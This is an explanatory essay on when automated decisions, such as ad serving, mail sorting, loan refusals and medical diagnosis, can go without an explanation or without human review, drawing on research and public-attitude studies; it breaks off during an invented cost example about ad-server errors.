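# When automated decisions need no explanation, and which may be fully automated

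## The claim that some automated decisions need no explanation

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions that a person would otherwise settle, or that no person could settle fast enough, such as which advertisement appears on a web page, whether a bank lends to an applicant, or which bin a letter goes into. Many of these systems are opaque. Their designers can measure how often the output is right, but cannot explain a particular output in a way that a customer, or often an engineer, could follow. Much research and some legislation is meant to make such explanations available. A smaller body of work examines when they are unnecessary.

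That work usually starts from a short passage by two computer scientists, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They named three kinds of system that need no explanation: ad servers, which choose the advertisements on web pages; postal code sorting, in which machines read addresses and route letters; and aircraft collision avoidance, which gives pilots instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They wrote that explanation is unnecessary if there are "no significant consequences for unacceptable results", or if the problem is "sufficiently well-studied and validated in real applications" that people trust the system's decision even though the system is imperfect.

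A system has to meet only one of the conditions. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not say which condition each system meets, but collision avoidance can qualify only through validation, since a wrong instruction could kill everyone aboard two aircraft. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020), a review of the field, cites the same passage for the view that interpretability is unnecessary when the problem is well known *and* has no strong consequences, and gives mail sorting and film recommendation as examples. That reading excludes collision avoidance, the only hard case among Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples.

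The conference tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017) adds another reason, which is to prevent people from gaming the system. Someone who knows exactly how a score works can raise it without improving what it was meant to measure. This is a reason to withhold an explanation, but it doesn't show that nobody needs one, and the person affected by the decision may need it badly.

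### The basic terms

Here, an *explanation* is an account a person can understand of how particular inputs led to a particular decision. "The bank refused the loan because your income is too low for the sum" is an example. This follows the definition in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), developed by a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The paper distinguishes an explanation from a general description of how a system works. By its test, a useful explanation lets an observer answer at least one of these questions: what were the main factors, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

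*Interpretability* is the degree to which a system's workings can be explained to a person in understandable terms. A flowchart of three yes-or-no questions is easy to interpret, while a neural network with millions of parameters is very hard to interpret. The type of model alone does not determine how interpretable a system is. Decision trees are the textbook case of an interpretable model. In an exercise at the tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez had the audience clap or stomp according to where a decision tree led them, and by the third, much larger tree, they were asking whether anyone could still explain its overall logic. Interpretability has no agreed formal definition, and Marcinkevičs and Vogt suspect that an all-purpose one may be neither feasible nor necessary.

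*Full automation* means that the system's output takes effect without a person approving that individual decision. For example, a sorting machine that drops a letter into the bin for Leeds without anyone checking is fully automated. British law has a similar concept. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Building the system does not count as involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports the view of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the data protection rules, that design happens before any real decision and so cannot influence a specific outcome.

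Here, whether a decision is fully automated depends on who approves it, regardless of the stakes. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) uses the term "automated decision-making" more narrowly, only for fully automated decisions that also have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The sorting machine would fall outside that definition.

*Human review* means that a person examines an individual output and has the power to change it, before or after it takes effect. A fully automated decision can still be open to human review. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of an insurer whose software sets the terms of a customer's contract, after which the customer can phone and ask a human to reconsider. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* sets a stricter test for whether a person took part in the decision. Rubber-stamping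 does not count, and somebody with the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision must be able to exercise real influence before it applies.

*Error tolerance* is the rate and severity of wrong decisions that those responsible are prepared to accept. A postal service might accept sending one letter in a thousand to the wrong town, but not destroying one in a thousand. The validation condition depends on this tolerance, because a *validated system* is one whose error rate somebody has measured under the conditions of its use and found acceptable.

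Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that the three systems "compute their output without human intervention". That is true of all three, but it is a weaker claim than full automation, because a person may still have to act on the output. A pilot, for example, usually flies the manoeuvre that the collision avoidance system calls for.

### Uncertainty can be measured, incompleteness cannot

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people may need an explanation even from a system with a good record because of incompleteness, a gap between what the system was built and tested to do and what people want from it. Measured accuracy cannot reveal this gap. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, using the example of a computer that estimates a missile's position by combining several sources of data. The estimate may be wrong, but engineers can calculate the likely size of the error and reason formally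 about the rest.

In statistical terms, the contrast is between quantified variance and unquantified bias. If *n* independent sensor readings each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*, so the engineer knows how much precision more readings add. But if every reading is wrong by the same unknown amount *b*, the average is also wrong by *b*, however large *n* is, and *b* cannot be detected from the readings. This is why Kim and Doshi-Velez told their audience that neither more data nor a cleverer algorithm will help.

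Their best example is medical. In the 1990s, a research project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In the data, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying because doctors considered them to be in grave danger and treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have sent away the patients who most needed care. Checking the model against more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who could read the model's rule about asthma would have spotted the problem at once.

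### Where incompleteness comes from

Doshi-Velez and Kim list five sources, of which scientific understanding is the purest. A scientist cannot write down in advance what would count as knowledge, so there is no score for the machine to maximise, and the best the scientist can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge. Marcinkevičs and Vogt mention physicists who used an interpretable classifier to discover new phases of a class of materials. A classifier that sorted the samples perfectly but could not be interpreted would not have served their purpose.

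Safety is harder to reconcile with the rest of the argument. For a complex task, nobody can list every scenario in which the system might fail or test every possible input. Yet aircraft collision avoidance, a safety system that faces an open-ended range of encounters, is on the list of systems that need no explanation. So a system must be able to meet the validation condition without exhaustive testing, through enough evidence from real use that people stop worrying about the untested cases. How much evidence is enough is a judgement, and the 2017 paper gives no rule for making it.

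Ethics is another case. A lender may want a "fair" system for approving loans but have a notion of fairness too abstract to put into code. Even a lender who has built in protections for particular groups can miss a bias they didn't think of. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Their gender bias came unintentionally from the text used to create them, and people noticed it only afterwards.

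Mismatched objectives arise when a system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might optimise for cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. The data on the stand-in can also be defective. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe a clinical dataset in which only surgery confirms the diagnosis, so patients treated without an operation have no reliable diagnosis on file. An accuracy figure from such a dataset leaves out a large share of the people the system is for.

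Competing objectives are another kind of gap, because each goal may be well defined. Privacy and accurate prediction conflict, and nobody knows in advance how much of one must be given up for a given amount of the other, or which trade-off people would accept. The tutorial's example is a set of drugs that all treat depression but have different side effects. Which side effects to risk is up to the patient, and one patient's choice doesn't show what another would choose.

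Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation one of several ways to make the effects of such gaps visible, and according to the tutorial, people may no longer need interpretability once they have formalised a goal. Researchers have formalised parts of privacy and fairness with precise definitions that a tester can check. The class of decisions that need no explanation can therefore grow, but it can also shrink when someone finds a pattern like the one in the asthma records in a system everybody had thought well understood.

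### Whether a decision needs an explanation, and whether it needs a person

Whether a decision needs an explanation and whether it may be fully automated are separate questions, but the 2017 passage conflates them, moving in consecutive sentences from the absence of human intervention to the absence of explanation. Either requirement can hold without the other, which human institutions show better than software does. A judge who hands down a criminal sentence must explain it so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error, so sentencing requires both a person and an explanation. A jury must also be made up of people, but as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note of American law, nobody can compel it to say why it believed a witness. One justification is that jurors who had to explain themselves in public might lean towards popular verdicts that are wrong in law. Another is that unrestricted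 challenges to jury reasoning would slow down the courts.

Software can refuse a loan with no person involved and still list the factors that decided it, such as payment history for one applicant and insufficient income for another. A sorting machine can also route a letter with no person involved, but without any explanation.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives the clearest argument for keeping the questions apart. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on what kind of entity made it. Nobody expects a doctor or a banker to be able to explain every decision, only the ones that call for it. A refused loan calls for an explanation whether a person or a machine refuses it. Robbins then draws the strict conclusion that machine learning should not be used for any decision that needs an explanation, and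 that such decisions should be automated, if at all, with rules that people have written by hand.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also holds that the final decision must be explainable, but arrives at nearly the opposite design. An opaque system may assist even in high-risk decisions, provided that a person makes the decision and can explain it without referring to the system's output. Buijsman requires a person because the model is opaque, whereas Robbins gives up the opaque model and can do without the person. Both positions are coherent, but the disagreement is hard to state without separating whether a decision needs an explanation from whether it may be fully automated.

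### Explanations at the time and explanations afterwards

Robbins's ban on machine learning rests on the assumption that an opaque system cannot supply the reason when somebody asks. The timing of the request matters a good deal. A doctor may say nothing about a diagnosis on the day and explain it a year later in court. People can usually do this without having planned to, although their accounts of their own reasoning are notoriously inaccurate. By contrast, Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an AI system keeps no record of its decisions unless its designers make it keep one, but if they do, it can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly.

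With that record, an investigator can rerun the decision. To test whether race affected a loan refusal, the investigator changes only the applicant's race in the stored inputs and sees whether the answer changes. Nobody has to understand how the model works, and the lender does not have to disclose the model. But if nobody recorded the applicants' ages, the investigator cannot find out which other inputs were standing in for age. Inputs such as photographs also have no gender field to change, so the investigator would need a second face that matched the first in every other respect.

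Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, dismiss the output of one popular kind of explanation software as rationalisation. The software fits a simple linear model to the opaque one around a single case and reports the linear model's weights as the reason for the decision. Steve, who was refused a loan, is told that a somewhat higher income would have got him the loan. Stacey, refused by the same system, would get different weights, because a linear approximation that fits the system near Steve's case does not fit it near hers. The criticism is sound, but it applies to the use of a substitute model. An investigator can avoid using one by rerunning the original system with Steve's income raised, which shows what that system would have decided.

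"Needs no explanation" can mean that nobody needs one when the decision is made, or that nobody will ever need one. The first claim is weaker and much easier to defend. A pilot with seconds to act has no use for a reason, but an investigator looking into a near miss the following week may want one very much, and can have it only if someone decided years earlier that the equipment should keep the data. The law tends to deal with explanations given after the decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions already taken.

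### What the two conditions leave open

The condition "no significant consequences" doesn't specify for whom. A misread postcode can delay a birthday card or a court summons, and the machine cannot distinguish between them. A later article, *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021), observes that many small disparities in loan decisions can accumulate into something that a check on single cases would miss. A system whose individual decisions all meet the condition might therefore still have significant consequences over a year.

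The validation condition has no threshold. Babic and colleagues defend trust without understanding by pointing to paracetamol, which people have taken for decades although nobody fully knows how it works. On this account, people trust the trials and the regulator behind the drug, and Babic and colleagues concede that institutions can abuse such trust. Kim and Doshi-Velez remark in the 2021 article that even in aviation, which has such institutions, safety guidelines and tests have sometimes proved incomplete, or people have subverted them.

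In 2017, the two authors did not say who "we" were in the phrase "we trust the system's decision". By 2021, they held that setting a system's objectives is a moral decision for the public and its representatives, not for technologists. They also wrote that targeted news and advertising were so new that there was no public consensus yet on what to allow. Ad servers had been first on their list of systems that need no explanation.

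## Deciding whether anyone needs a reason

The same automated decision can need no explanation for one person and a detailed one for another. Someone who sees an advertisement for shoes will rarely care why it appeared, but the engineer who maintains the ad server may have to find out. Deciding whether an explanation is needed therefore starts with listing who might ask for one and what each person would do with it. Researchers often skip this step. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of work on self-driving vehicles, found that only 67 of 135 papers said whom their explanations were for. In the rest, the explanations evidently suited technical users trying to understand a model's predictions.

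### Who might ask, and what for

The person affected by a decision usually wants to contest it or do better next time. A borrower who learns that the bank recorded the wrong income can have the record corrected, and one who learns that their income was too low can ask for a smaller loan.

The operator, the person who uses the system's output, needs a reason in order to decide whether to follow it. Robbins considers this the main moral purpose of explanation because it gives a human control over the result. On this view, the explanation is meant for the operator even when someone else bears the consequences. Software that finds a brain tumour might highlight the parts of the scan that influenced it most, which a doctor can assess but the patient probably can't. Similarly, a borrower who is told that their debts are too high for their income needs some knowledge of lending to judge whether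 that ratio justifies a refusal. Robbins accepts that the borrower may still deserve an explanation for another purpose, such as contesting a mistake.

Developers want to find and fix faults. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) surveyed 58 works, of which 21 gave debugging or improving a model as a reason for wanting to understand it, and 26 gave building trust.

Regulators decide whether a system may operate, and investigators work out what happened after it fails. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes P7001, a transparency scheme from the engineering association IEEE, which treats safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses as separate groups alongside end users and the wider public. A certifier needs to know how the system was tested and may not care about any single decision. The scheme's scale for end users runs from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2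 offer only general information about how the system works. Level 3 adds answers to "why?" about a specific case, level 4 adds answers to "what if?", and level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user.

One event can call for very different explanations, depending on who needs them. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) imagine a partly self-driving car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, and nothing more. An engineer investigating afterwards needs a record of every part of the car's decision-making. Neither explanation would be useful to the other person.

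Job titles are a poor guide to who needs an explanation. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people adopted the viewpoints of several roles at different times, including roles they did not hold. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends that designers consult representative samples of everyone with a stake in the system, and take its actual setting into account, before deciding what it should explain.

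### Three conditions for owing an explanation

Nearly every system will have someone on the list who would find an explanation useful, but explanations take time and effort, so usefulness alone doesn't mean that anyone owes them one. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, new doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors don't. Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost, including creating and storing decision logs, and consider an explanation socially useful only when its total benefits exceed its total costs.

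Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the Berkman Klein working group, looked at when society already obliges human decision-makers to explain themselves, and found three conditions:

1. Somebody acted on the decision in a way that affects a person other than the decision-maker.
2. There is value in knowing whether the decision was wrong.
3. There is some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur.

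An investor who loses their own money doesn't owe anyone an explanation of their strategy, but one who loses a client's money may well owe the client one. Knowing about an error is usually useful for assigning blame and compensation, though it can also improve later decisions. A casino that loses a round of roulette has no use for the gambler's reasoning, since it can't recover the money and the situation won't recur.

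A decision's inputs can make people suspect an error, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon. So can its outcome, as when a self-driving car veers off an empty road. The setting alone can also raise suspicion. Company directors can benefit themselves at the shareholders' expense, so society may want them to explain their decisions in advance, even if nothing looks wrong.

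Each condition can hold to a different degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another, so no single condition decides whether an explanation is needed. People demand an explanation on weaker evidence of error when the injury is serious and a court could put it right, and they may demand one for minor harm when the evidence of error is strong.

### A refused loan and a misrouted letter

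A loan refusal affects someone else, and the applicant can use the reason, but they may have no grounds to suspect an error. An applicant might have grounds if they knew that the lender never checked their credit report, or that a neighbour with the same income and debts got a loan, but most applicants know neither. Robbins asks how someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused would find out that they had reason to complain. A lender could then escape the duty to explain because its system hides the evidence that would trigger it.

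The working group's account suggests two ways to address this. First, a lender has an incentive to serve itself at the borrower's expense, much as directors have incentives to serve themselves, so the lending relationship may be reason enough to require an explanation. Second, statistics can take the place of individual suspicion. In some American discrimination cases, including those about housing and employment, the decision-maker must explain itself if figures show that its decisions disproportionately exclude a race or gender. A regulator or the lender can compile such figures, though a single applicant can't.

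A letter for Leeds that arrives in Lincoln is proof of an error, so nobody needs grounds to suspect one. But the recipient has little use for the reason, because learning that the machine read a 7 as a 1 doesn't bring the letter any sooner. The recipient wants the post office to forward the letter and perhaps to pay for the delay, and payment doesn't require a reason. Under strict liability, the law already makes whoever causes an injury pay for it, regardless of why they acted as they did.

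Besides the stakes, it matters whether people can tell from the outcome that a decision was wrong. They can with a wrongly sorted letter, but a wrong refusal looks exactly like a right one, so a reason is worth more for a refusal.

In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) object that even mail sorting needs explanations, because engineers may have to debug the software or look for security risks. They say the same of the other systems that Doshi-Velez and Kim exempted. An aviation company has to stay in control of every situation its collision avoidance equipment might meet, and the public wants some insight into how advertisers profile people. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that the list of exempt systems ignores who would receive the explanations, and that for almost any topic some group needs them. They still accept the two general grounds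 for exemption, low stakes and thorough validation.

They are right about the missing recipients, but if every possible use of an explanation counts as a need, every system needs one and there is nothing left to decide. Robbins distinguishes useful explanations from required ones. Meteorologists might learn a lot from an explanation of an accurate machine forecast, but nobody wrongs them by using the forecast without one. An engineer debugging a sorting machine is mostly in the same position. Security is a harder case, because the public would be harmed if someone could print a mark that diverted other people's post. Even then, the engineers would need to understand how the machine treats many different envelopes. Neither they nor anyone else would need a reason for each letter while the letters are going through.

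### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins argues that the need for a reason depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it, and compares AI with children. Robbins's daughter has to explain why she hit her brother, but nobody minds if she can't explain why she started dancing. It would be odd to conclude from the first case that children in general must be explainable.

A rule requiring explanations from all AI would therefore cover many harmless uses. When software flags a card payment as fraudulent, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. Such software should be judged by how often it is right. Another of Robbins's examples is Corti, a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. (Robbins calls the percentages accuracy rates.) Robbins argues that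 if Corti misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. That holds only if operators listen as carefully as before. In a footnote, Robbins concedes that they may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one.

Robbins poses a dilemma for decisions that do need a reason. Suppose a bank's model gives a reason for every loan decision. The reasons are useful only if somebody can tell good ones from bad ones. A loan officer should overturn a refusal based on the applicant's height and the neighbours' skin colour, and accept one based on income and rent. But if the officer already knows which considerations should count, the bank can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. If nobody knows which considerations should count, the explanation can't justify the decision. For example, a program that gave a reason for each brushstroke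 of a modern painting might be interesting, but nobody could use the reasons to reject a brushstroke.

The argument moves too quickly from knowing which considerations count to knowing how much each should count. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a kind of model that people can interpret directly, the sparse linear model, which adds up a small number of terms:

score = *c*₁*φ*₁ + *c*₂*φ*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*φ*ₖ

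Each *φ* is a feature that people understand, such as the ratio of income to rent, and each *c* is its weight. Bankers can choose the features but may not know whether savings should weigh twice as much as rent or five times as much, so the bank uses machine learning to estimate the weights from records of past loans. Each product *cφ* is exactly what that feature contributed to the score, so the bank can still explain the decision by giving an applicant the terms that counted most against them. Robbins could correctly reply that the finished weights are just another hard-coded rule, but the bank needed machine learning to find them.

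Image recognition is a bigger problem for the dilemma. Beaudouin and colleagues mention a classifier that can mistake a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Anyone who learned that snow was the reason would reject it, yet nobody can write a rule about pixel brightness that distinguishes dogs from wolves. People can recognise a bad reason without being able to list the good ones, so being able to check an explanation doesn't make machine learning redundant.

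One of Robbins's own examples illustrates the same point. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled two young Black people as gorillas. Robbins says that nobody would have been satisfied with a general remark about resemblance to the training images, because people wanted to know which features of that photograph had produced the label. Neither they nor Google could have written a photo classifier by hand. If such labels need a reason and machine learning may not be used to produce them, the only option left is to do without automatic labels. That may be right for some labels, but it means giving up a capability that no ordinary program can replace.

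Robbins argues that many image classifications need no explanation. Dermatologists find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like, nobody requires them to, and if the software calls a mole malignant, the result is only a biopsy. But a melanoma that the software passes as harmless gets no biopsy, and that is the worse mistake. Robbins also notes that one such classifier performed poorly on dark skin, and argues that this was a failure of performance, not explanation. This seems right, because error rates broken down by skin colour would expose the fault, while a reason for any single classification probably would not.

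### The medical case for accuracy

The most developed argument that good results can substitute for reasons concerns medicine. The philosopher Alex John London made it in 2019, and *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets it out before criticising it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain.

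London argues more broadly that explanations deserve trust only where people understand the causes well. A structural engineer can calculate the loads on an arch and say why it will stand. Medical theory is much less complete, and convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials disproved this theory. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those taking the supplements developed the disease more often than the control group. London concludes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" if a less accurate model brings no additional benefit to make up for its errors.

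Drugs are a loose comparison for opaque diagnostic systems. A doctor who prescribes aspirin doesn't need to know how it works, but does know that this patient is getting it for pain. With an opaque diagnostic system, the doctor doesn't know the reason for this patient's diagnosis. London's better evidence is that doctors often can't give such a reason for their own judgments either. They adjust for age, other illnesses and much else that the trials never covered, and they can't always say how.

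London also gives a different reading of the pneumonia model, which scored patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, passed over a more accurate neural network in favour of a readable model whose weight for asthma they could change by hand. London's objection is that the low score was the right answer to a different question. The risk of death for a patient with asthma is an average over the care such patients receive:

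P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive care) × P(intensive care | asthma) + P(death | asthma, no intensive care) × P(no intensive care | asthma)

As an example with invented figures, if 95% of these patients go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and 40% of the others die, the overall risk of death is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.40, or just under 7%. A model that reports 7% is correct about patients under standard care, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the 40% figure. London therefore proposes specifying the decision, testing the system on that decision, and restricting it to tested uses.

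But somebody has to notice that there are two questions. A direct test of the decision to send patients home would need records of asthma patients who went without intensive care. Few exist, and no hospital could ethically create more. Reading the model revealed the problem without endangering anyone, but this worked only because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia. London points out that all patients' results reflect the treatment they got, so other weights may have the same defect without looking odd to any doctor, and correcting the asthma weight doesn't fix them. The case is a good argument for having experts inspect a model before anyone uses it, but it doesn't show that each patient needs a reason for the decision.

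### Replies to London

Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy benefits no one if doctors ignore the system, and that doctors may well prefer one they understand. They cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which some pathologists wanted the software to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge themselves. For the second group, knowing why the software had picked an area could matter more than its accuracy. This argument is about whether doctors will use a system, so it would lose its force if they came to trust opaque ones.

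Their second, stronger reply is that a more accurate diagnosis doesn't automatically make patients healthier, because the benefit depends on what doctors and patients do with it. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, which researchers call algorithm aversion. This is more common among experts, after a visible mistake, and when the system seems opaque. A readable system with slightly lower accuracy could therefore do patients more good, but this has to be measured, because a readable system's accuracy doesn't automatically improve health either. London also wanted trials that measure results for patients, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to prefer until that evidence exists.

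Hatherley and colleagues also question whether accuracy and interpretability conflict. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, which is often the kind used in medicine. Rudin argues that a model people can read is easier to improve and so may end up more accurate.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, respond that requiring an explanation can never raise the best achievable performance and may lower it. The explainable algorithms for a job are a subset of all the algorithms that could do it, and the best member of a subset can't be better than the best member of the whole set. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how large the loss is. The loss may be zero, in which case Rudin is right for that job.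 The argument also doesn't show that developers will find the best algorithm, and Rudin's claim is about what happens when they look for it.

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They think much of the literature confuses an opaque system with one that decides alone. They find the case against opaque systems that decide alone compelling, mainly because a patient has a right to understand and appeal the decision, but they see no general bar to opaque systems that advise a clinician. Doctors already often work without explanations, since up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and about half the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone.

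One step in their argument resembles Robbins's dilemma. A clinician who has other evidence about a treatment can weigh the system's recommendation against that evidence and give the patient a rationale without knowing the system's reasons, while a clinician with no other evidence couldn't judge those reasons even if the system gave them. This step leaves out clinicians who have some evidence, but not enough to tell whether the system is wrong. A reason could help them at least notice that the system had relied on something absurd.

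The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* reports an argument by Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is enough to justify everyday clinical decisions, and that the best reason to demand scientific explanations is that they could improve the care of future patients. If so, the patient being treated may not be the one who gains most from an explanation, and the person who needs it is a researcher, who can wait for it.

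### Whether the public prefers accuracy or explanation

Two groups of researchers have asked members of the public directly. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and debating. They considered four uses of AI, and for each one they chose between three systems. System A explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert, B gave a partial explanation and matched the expert, and C gave no explanation and beat the expert. The votes of all 36 jurors were:

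| Scenario | A: full explanation, least accurate | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons fit the working group's condition that knowing about an error must be useful. A rejected job applicant can learn what to improve, and an offender can learn what to work on. A stroke patient needs treatment, and jurors noted that such patients don't usually ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis. Jurors also questioned what accuracy meant outside medicine. They thought there was no single best person for a job, and some thought the data on offenders was too subjective for accuracy to matter much.

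The study's design may partly explain the contrast between the medical scenarios and the others. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while in the others they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruiters. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear and did not take them from real systems. Some jurors who voted for accuracy still valued explanations. In the kidney scenario, 33 of 36 jurors chose the system without explanations, but 13 still thought it at least fairly important for an individual to receive one.

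Doctors may see things differently. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, although nobody asked them to give up any accuracy for it.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that AI be explainable in twenty uses, even if it performed accurately. The median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person, so these respondents did not treat a human decision-maker as a substitute for an explanation. Samples representative of the two countries gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. In a further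 experiment that varied the details within each use, people wanted explanations more when the stakes were high and when the AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines.

People's answers changed when they had to trade accuracy for explanation. Nussberger and colleagues gave them a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable AI at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. In the larger of the two studies that used the slider, with 1,344 Americans, the average response was −0.32, on the accuracy side of 0, which marked indifference. High stakes and scarcity had made people want explanations more, but in this trade-off they moved people further towards accuracy, though the effects were extremely small.

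Participants' answers varied widely. The published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, more than four times the average lean, so a substantial minority probably favoured explanation. The instructions described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues admit may have swayed people towards it. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is also hardly a realistic alternative. Asking people to choose between 90% accuracy with reasons and 93% without would better show what they would accept in practice.

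Both groups asked people to choose a system before anyone had gained or lost from its decisions. Some Coventry jurors compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner needs to know only that they have won, not the order in which the balls came out. A patient the system passes over is more likely to ask why. Rueda and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI allocates medical resources, a requirement that would rule out the system that 33 of the 36 jurors chose.

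## Estimating what errors cost: web advertising

The first of Doshi-Velez and Kim's grounds for doing without explanations is that bad results have no significant consequences. A rough calculation can test this. For each kind of error, multiply the number of decisions by the share that go wrong in that way and by the average harm, then add up the results:

expected cost = *N* × (*p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*h*ₖ)

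Here *N* is the number of decisions in a given period, each *p* is the rate of one kind of error, and each *h* is the average harm from one such error. *N* usually comes from logs, and checking a sample gives an estimate of the rates. The harms are mostly guesses, and some of them, such as humiliation, are hard to convert into money. The sum is still useful when one kind of error does a hundred times as much harm as another, because the guesses can be badly wrong without changing which error matters most.

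Two systems with the same expected cost can still differ in important ways. If people don't notice an error, nobody complains, so the operator underestimates how often it happens and it continues. A refund or an apology won't put right an error that is hard to reverse, and the difficulty of reversing it also counts against automating the decision fully. A total loss of $10,000 is much worse when it falls on one person than when a million people lose a cent each.

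### How an ad server chooses an advertisement

On the open web, many companies take part in choosing an advertisement. On a platform such as Facebook, one company runs the whole process, which makes it easier to describe. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, divide it into two phases. First, the advertiser submits the text, picture and link, selects an audience, and sets a budget and an objective, such as views, clicks or sales. The second phase takes place whenever a user's page has a free slot, and lasts a fraction of a second:

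1. The server finds the advertisements whose audience includes this user. It may leave out an advertiser whose advertisement the user has just seen, or hold one back so that its budget lasts the day.
2. For each remaining advertisement, a model estimates how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the link.
3. The server holds an auction, which combines that estimate with the advertiser's bid and a score for the quality of the advertisement.
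4. The winner appears on the page, and the user's response becomes data for later predictions.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the auction formula that Facebook's parent company, Meta, uses:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 for a click, and the model estimates a 1% chance that this user will click. A bookshop bids $1, and the model estimates a 4% chance. If their quality scores are equal, the bookshop wins because its expected value is 4 cents and the shoe shop's is 2. Meta usually sets the bids itself, within the advertiser's budget, and does not show the advertiser any of the numbers in the formula.

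### A million bad advertisements and twenty thousand missing ones

The following figures are invented. An ad server makes 100 million choices in a day and makes two kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Rate | Number of errors | Average harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing an irrelevant advertisement | 1% | 1,000,000 | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| Withholding a job advertisement from a woman the employer wanted to reach | 0.02% | 20,000 | $10 | $200,000 |

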